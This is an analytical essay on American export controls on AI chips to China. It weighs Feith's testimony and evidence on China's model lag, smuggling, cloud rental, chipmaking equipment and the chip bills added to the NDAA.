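Chinese models are only months behind American ones. If compute is decisive, the gap should be much larger, because China has so much less of it. Using an index that combines many tests of capability, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

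Estimates in percentages make the gap sound smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 percent, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 percent in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages depend heavily on the test, because models that answer nearly every question correctly will score alike even if they differ greatly on harder work.

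Months are easier to interpret, but they depend on the method too. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models at intervals, so an analyst must choose whether to compare a model with the nearest rival above it, the nearest below it, or a smoothed trend. The choice can matter a lot. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) lagged by four months and 8 index points in early 2026, but the index has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take almost seven months.

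A rough calculation shows that a lag of seven months is surprisingly short. McGuire reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 4.2 times a year. If computing power were all that mattered, a country seven months behind would have a little under half as much as the leader. A country with a fifth as much would be more than thirteen months behind, and one with a fortieth, about Huawei's share of 2026 production, would be two and a half years behind.

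Chinese labs are doing much better than that, for several reasons. They can concentrate their chips on a few training runs, while American companies spread theirs over many experiments and far more customers. They have also had to find efficient methods. Bloomberg Intelligence describes them as taking a leaner path than American labs, perhaps with some loss of performance. They also copy American models. Feith himself complained that Chinese labs train on the outputs of these models at scale, a practice called distillation.

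The figures cannot separate efficiency from copying, which have different implications. American labs can adopt an efficient method once it becomes public and apply it with more chips. Copying works only while there is a better model to copy, so it helps a country follow closely more than it helps it lead. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) suggested in November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls and the American crackdown on distillation as causes.

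The comparisons may also understate the American lead, because they cover only released models. The lead is clearer in some areas. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, performed "significantly below" the latest frontier models at cyber tasks. That result supports Feith, who had pointed to Mythos's cyber capabilities as a warning.

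Other results support him less. Zhipu built GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips, and it codes about as well as American models. A later version, GLM-5.2, topped a worldwide ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions and dozens of Chinese labs, each strong enough to change the economics of the industry. The Institute for Progress had argued that more compute would let the United States support far more frontier AI companies than China.

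Over the whole period, the evidence supports a weaker claim than Feith's. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese developers say they lack chips. But in April 2026 Chinese models were about as far behind as they had been on average since 2023, even though the controls had tightened several times. The lag might have vanished without the controls, but the widening gap in chips has not yet produced a widening gap in released models.

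The contest may also be about more than having the best model. Kyle Chan testified to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, wide adoption, and physical uses of AI such as robots. He attributed this partly to China's shortage of compute and capital. Wide adoption also requires many chips, so the shortage could hurt China there even if its best models keep pace.

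### Do controls push China to build its own chips?

Opponents argue that the controls force China to make the chips it can no longer buy. Huawei expects AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Oxford Economics found that China sped up its long-standing chip effort after American restrictions began in 2019 (*US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push*, 2026).

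Feith replied that China came to dominate or master solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail, electric vehicles, ships, drones and telecoms without facing comparable American controls. He said that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the recent rules, and that it struggles where controls are effective. He argued that selling China more chips would "subsidize" the Chinese effort.

Feith's list is good evidence that Beijing would want its own chip industry even without an embargo, and Oxford Economics likewise doubts that H200 sales will deter it from building one. But a ban can still make a government work harder at a goal it already had. To show that the controls haven't sped China up, Feith would need an estimate of how its chip industry would have grown without them, and he didn't give one.

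Leading-edge chips are also much harder to make than solar panels or trains, which further weakens the comparison. Feith's clearest case is extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which Washington has worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep out of China. Only ASML makes them, even though no embargo held back American or Japanese companies, so China's failure to build one is little evidence about the effect of controls. But the controls did stop China from buying the machines that TSMC can buy.

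SMIC's repeated passes with older machines slow production and add defects. The Institute for Progress cites estimates that only 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's AI chips come out usable, and thinks the figure for Nvidia's Blackwell chips is probably 60 to 80 percent. SMIC's best process in mass production fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to build an advanced lithography machine until after 2030.

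Huawei has responded by stacking layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that this fits 54 percent more transistors into the same area of its 2026 phone chip. The export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an AI chip until 2030, and Nvidia is likely to stack denser layers two years earlier. Even so, Huawei would need the technique less if it could buy better chipmaking machines, so the controls seem to be steering Chinese engineers towards a way around them.

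Huang's argument that Chinese labs would improve Huawei's software also has some support. Epoch AI thinks they could, as American labs did with Nvidia's, but for now Huawei's software remains years behind.

Huawei's limited output helps settle one question in the dispute over sales, which is whether Nvidia's chips would replace Huawei's or add to them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said that Chinese developers who turn to domestic chipmakers "can't get the volume", according to Egypt Independent. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, imported chips mostly add to China's total.

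CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says that in the long run, controls "can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them". In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for China, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least thirteen times its 2026 output but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

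### If superintelligence is not close

Delaying China's AI progress is worth more if something important happens during the delay. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) bases its case for looser controls on this point. It argues that if AI that far exceeds people at all mental tasks were a few years away, and only the best chips could produce it, holding China back briefly could give the United States a permanent advantage. If not, strict controls shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese companies. The essay, published in February, judged that scaling had "hit a wall" and that models had become commodities.

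AI models have kept improving. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Mythos's cyber capabilities also count against the idea that only useful applications were still to come.

Feith's case does not depend on superintelligence being near, and fast progress does not prove that it is. He never used the word in his testimony. He spoke of cyberattacks, surveillance, targeting and commercial competition, where even a temporary lead can matter. The lead matters more when progress is faster. A seven-month lag amounts to about 8 points on the index at the present rate, and would amount to 3.5 at the slower one.

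## The gaps he wants closed, and the bills he supports

An American lead in computing power is worth less if Chinese companies can still get American chips. Feith told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that these companies were smuggling the chips, renting them and buying them through subsidiaries abroad. He also said that China was still importing the machines to make its own chips, and that its labs were copying American models. He backed six bills in response, calling them "interlocking and complementary".

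By early December congressional leaders had agreed to put three of the six into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying that Scott had not previously signalled support for the measures. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final text.

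| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone astray | Agreed for the NDAA |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including by allied companies | Agreed for the NDAA |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months and let Congress block other licences | Agreed for the NDAA |
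| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips rented through the cloud | Not among the three, though the Overwatch Act has language on the subject |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identify foreign actors who copy closed American models, and warn the owners | Not among the three |
| Chip EQUIP Act | Keep Chinese equipment out of American chip factories that receive public money | Not among the three |

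### Smuggling

Smugglers exploit the many countries where a company may lawfully buy chips that may not be sold to China. A firm in one of them orders servers containing Nvidia chips, and someone further down the supply chain sends the servers on to China.

Feith takes his figure for the scale of smuggling from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, which is roughly the bottom of the range. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

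Epoch AI also says that 300,000 is about a quarter of the compute China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal supply of about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then be a third of China's total at the median, a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end. They probably matter less for inference than these shares suggest, because China's legal supply includes many H20s, and H100-equivalents understate the H20's usefulness for inference. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts legal purchases from foreign suppliers at over 460,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of which comes from some 1.5 million H20s.

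Other evidence is patchier. CNAS, where Feith is a fellow, published a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips (CNAS 2025). The listed stock implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, but the researchers thought the data were probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares trade records in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap this large is consistent with smuggling.

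The largest criminal case is still an allegation. In March 2026 federal prosecutors indicted a co-founder and board director of Super Micro, a server maker and one of Nvidia's largest customers, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move restricted chips to China through Malaysia. Feith also cited a Reuters report that Super Micro's buyers included two Chinese universities close to the People's Liberation Army, both already on the Entity List. The report is more specific about the army than the July 2025 letter he signed, but a sale to a university doesn't prove military use.

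Nvidia's Jensen Huang had long denied that smugglers were getting the company's best chips into China. On 3 December he told the Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was his first public admission of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the law and blamed the smuggling on a supply chain too complicated to track.

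Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang said Nvidia had tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed but "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating. Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, but estimates of its scale still depend on inference.

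Feith's remedy is the Chip Security Act. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The department could choose among several, including location checks and periodic audits.

A location check can work by timing a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a query, and the chip sends back a reply that only it could have produced. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. But the check works only if the chip is switched on and connected. Huang told the senators that servers often sit in their boxes for weeks or months, and during that time only an inspection can find them.

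Inspections have weaknesses too. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a buyer who expects one can move things beforehand. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, also thinks the deadlines are far too long.

The chip industry has opposed the bill, but it will struggle to argue that tracking is impossible. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November report in MIT Technology Review, Nvidia privately told the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Foster, that his tracking requirements were technically feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install software that can track processors for US government audits.

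### Does smuggling show that the controls work?

Feith told the senators that Chinese efforts to smuggle chips, along with complaints from Chinese labs and officials, were "signs of a policy that is biting".

This is partly right, because buyers would not take the risk and trouble of smuggling if Huawei could sell them enough chips of the same quality. But smuggling is evidence that China wants the chips, and is only weak evidence of how well the controls keep them out. If there had been little smuggling, Feith could have credited the controls with stopping it, so he can't reasonably also count it as a success when a third of China's compute arrives illegally.

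The two claims are compatible if controls make chips scarcer and more expensive without cutting off the supply. Measuring this effect would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls and how much extra they pay smugglers, but Feith gave neither figure. The shortages that Chinese executives describe are better evidence for his case, because they persist despite the smuggled chips.

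The scale of smuggling supports the case for enforcement more than it supports the claim that the controls have worked. By Epoch AI's median estimate, stopping smuggling entirely would have left China with about a third less compute. Enforcement would also cost Nvidia some revenue, because Nvidia earns money from the first sale of chips that later end up in China.

### Renting chips through the cloud

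A Chinese lab can use American chips without importing any. It can pay a cloud company for remote access to chips in Southeast Asia, the Middle East or even, as Feith pointed out, Ashburn, Virginia. Export controls traditionally apply when an item crosses a border, and here the chip stays where it is. The Biden administration issued a restriction on remote access in its final days, but the Trump administration undid it and had not replaced it when Feith testified.

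Scott said at the December hearing that there were reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). It is less clear how much computing power they rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* makes a rough estimate, starting from about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. It subtracts chips sold to China, sold to companies that don't offer cloud services, or set aside for the leading American labs, which leaves about 9 million for rent. If Chinese companies rented a tenth of those, the rented compute would equal about half of the compute inside China, but the size of the market doesn't prove that they rent that much.

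The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control this kind of rental the way it controls exports. Leaders left it out of the defence package, but the Overwatch Act now includes language on remote access that Senator Dave McCormick supported. The administration's rules of November 2026 also deal with rentals to Chinese customers.

Unlike a seller, a cloud company that rents out a chip keeps it, sees who is paying and can cut the customer off later, which weakens the case for a complete ban. A government that wanted influence over Chinese labs might prefer them to rent, if it could be sure who the customers were. Feith objects that most of the strategic benefit still goes to China, which is true for as long as the rental lasts.

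### Chinese companies abroad

From 2022, American rules restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, whether in China or elsewhere. The Biden administration later folded those restrictions into its AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025 without formally replacing it. Feith believes this created a gap that let a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore buy servers full of Blackwells, even though its parent in China could not buy the chips.

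On Sunday 31 May 2026, days before his testimony, BIS stated that such sales need a licence. Feith took the statement as a sign that Chinese companies had been using the gap for months. He did not say how many chips they had bought. He wanted Congress to find out what companies had shipped, to whom, and on what guidance from BIS. The answers would help establish who was at fault, since a sale could have been lawful if the restriction had lapsed. He also suspected another gap, which would let Chinese companies order advanced chips directly from manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung.

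The Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

Subsidiaries also help companies avoid the Entity List. In 2025 the Commerce Department briefly adopted an Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended a listing to any foreign company at least half owned by a listed one. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation. A listed company can therefore keep buying through a subsidiary until BIS lists the subsidiary too. BIS has been slow to do this, and Feith said additions in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade. His candidates for listing include SMEE, China's leading maker of lithography tools, and dozens of factories that reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei.

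The Affiliates Rule is a better example of effective Chinese coercion than most of those Feith discussed in 2023. It is also a warning about his current programme, because Beijing has a reason to threaten again if Washington drops a control under pressure. The Chinese embassy has already objected to the three bills in the defence package. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes its spokesman as warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to those chains. Putting the controls into law would make them harder for a president to trade away but would not prevent retaliation.

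### Chipmaking equipment

Feith thinks chipmaking equipment may be the most important export-control issue, because a chip provides computing power today but a machine lets China make chips for years. He said, without giving totals, that China still buys enormous quantities of equipment from Dutch and Japanese suppliers and from American companies that export from overseas factories. The Dutch supplier ASML has told investors to expect about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

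The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American export controls. If they did not, Washington could restrict their companies' machines on the ground that the machines rely on American technology. The bill would reach ASML's immersion lithography tools, a step below the EUV machines China already cannot buy. It would also cover maintenance and spare parts, which would affect machines already in Chinese factories. An earlier draft banned servicing of restricted tools outright, but negotiators softened this to a requirement that ASML get American permission.

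The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) that the Dutch government rejects American authority over Dutch exports, and that members of parliament have urged it to resist the bill. ASML argues that a forced blockade would speed up China's own toolmaking. A fifth of ASML's revenue is at stake, but its warning is probably more plausible for these older tools than for EUV, since Chinese toolmakers have less catching up to do.

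Feith's best example of a successful control is the EUV ban, which Washington achieved by working with the Netherlands. Under the MATCH Act, Washington would threaten to override that same government. The threat may lead to an agreement within the 150 days, and Feith is right that American limits achieve less while Dutch and Japanese companies fill the orders. But if the Dutch refused to help enforce the rules, Washington would have to police a foreign company's machines, parts and engineers largely by itself.

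Feith also worries about Chinese equipment entering the United States. The Chip EQUIP Act would keep subsidised American factories from relying on Chinese chipmaking machines. He wants the Commerce Department to secure data centres against Chinese power inverters, transformers and other hardware that someone could manipulate remotely.

### Direct sales

The AI Overwatch Act would write Trump's refusal to sell Blackwell chips to China into law for 18 months. Negotiators had cut the period from two years, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by the office of Senator Jim Banks, the bill's Republican sponsor. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to approve each export separately. It would first certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity or help unauthorised users gain remote access, according to WBIW's *Sen.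 Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Congress would have 30 days to block a licence.

The bill is weaker than Feith's own position. He criticised the decision to allow exports of the H20, but the bill would leave the much stronger H200 available under licence. It would mainly stop a president from approving Blackwell chips during the ban and make other approvals slower and more public. If it becomes law in December 2026, the ban will end around the middle of 2028 unless Congress renews it.

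In August the White House and the technology industry opposed all three bills (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). In September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued for leaving the provisions out to avoid harming the American chip industry. In 2025 similar lobbying, with White House support, had removed Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips.

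The Blackwell ban would cost Nvidia little immediately, because the company already cannot sell Blackwells to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there. It would mainly lose the chance to sell them if Trump changes his mind. The provisions on other chips could cost it more, since it made $2.4 billion in a single quarter from licensed sales of those chips to China before it stopped shipping them.

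The bills have an unusual range of supporters. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, backs all three, as do the conservative groups American Compass and Heritage Action. Rocco reports in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, also backs all three.

### Copying American models

Chip controls do nothing to stop distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. Feith called this "the mass IP theft of the AI age" and complained that the administration had recognised the problem in an April memo but not acted.

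Distillation is a standard technique and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Feith objected to labs using it without permission or payment. He compared this to China's theft of intellectual property by hacking, which he said the United States had failed to counter for about two decades.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, as Feith describes it, would set up a framework for identifying foreign actors who extract technical features of closed American models and for sharing threat information with the models' owners. This is close to the "name and shame" approach he found inadequate, though good warnings could help companies block the accounts involved.

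### Chip instruction sets

In the summer of 2026 Feith added instruction set architectures to his list of chokepoints. He wrote about them in *The Wall Street Journal* with Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. *China Presses a Weakness in America's Tech Policy* describes these architectures as the language in which software tells a processor what to do, such as perform a calculation or move data.

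Two instruction sets, x86 and Arm, have dominated mainstream computing for more than twenty years. Intel and AMD are almost the only companies that design x86 chips, which run most personal computers and servers. Arm, which dominates smartphones and is spreading into cars, defence systems and AI, has historically licensed its technology to many other chip designers. Feith and Goodrich argue that Washington spent a decade securing factories, lithography, packaging and critical minerals while barely considering who controls instruction sets.
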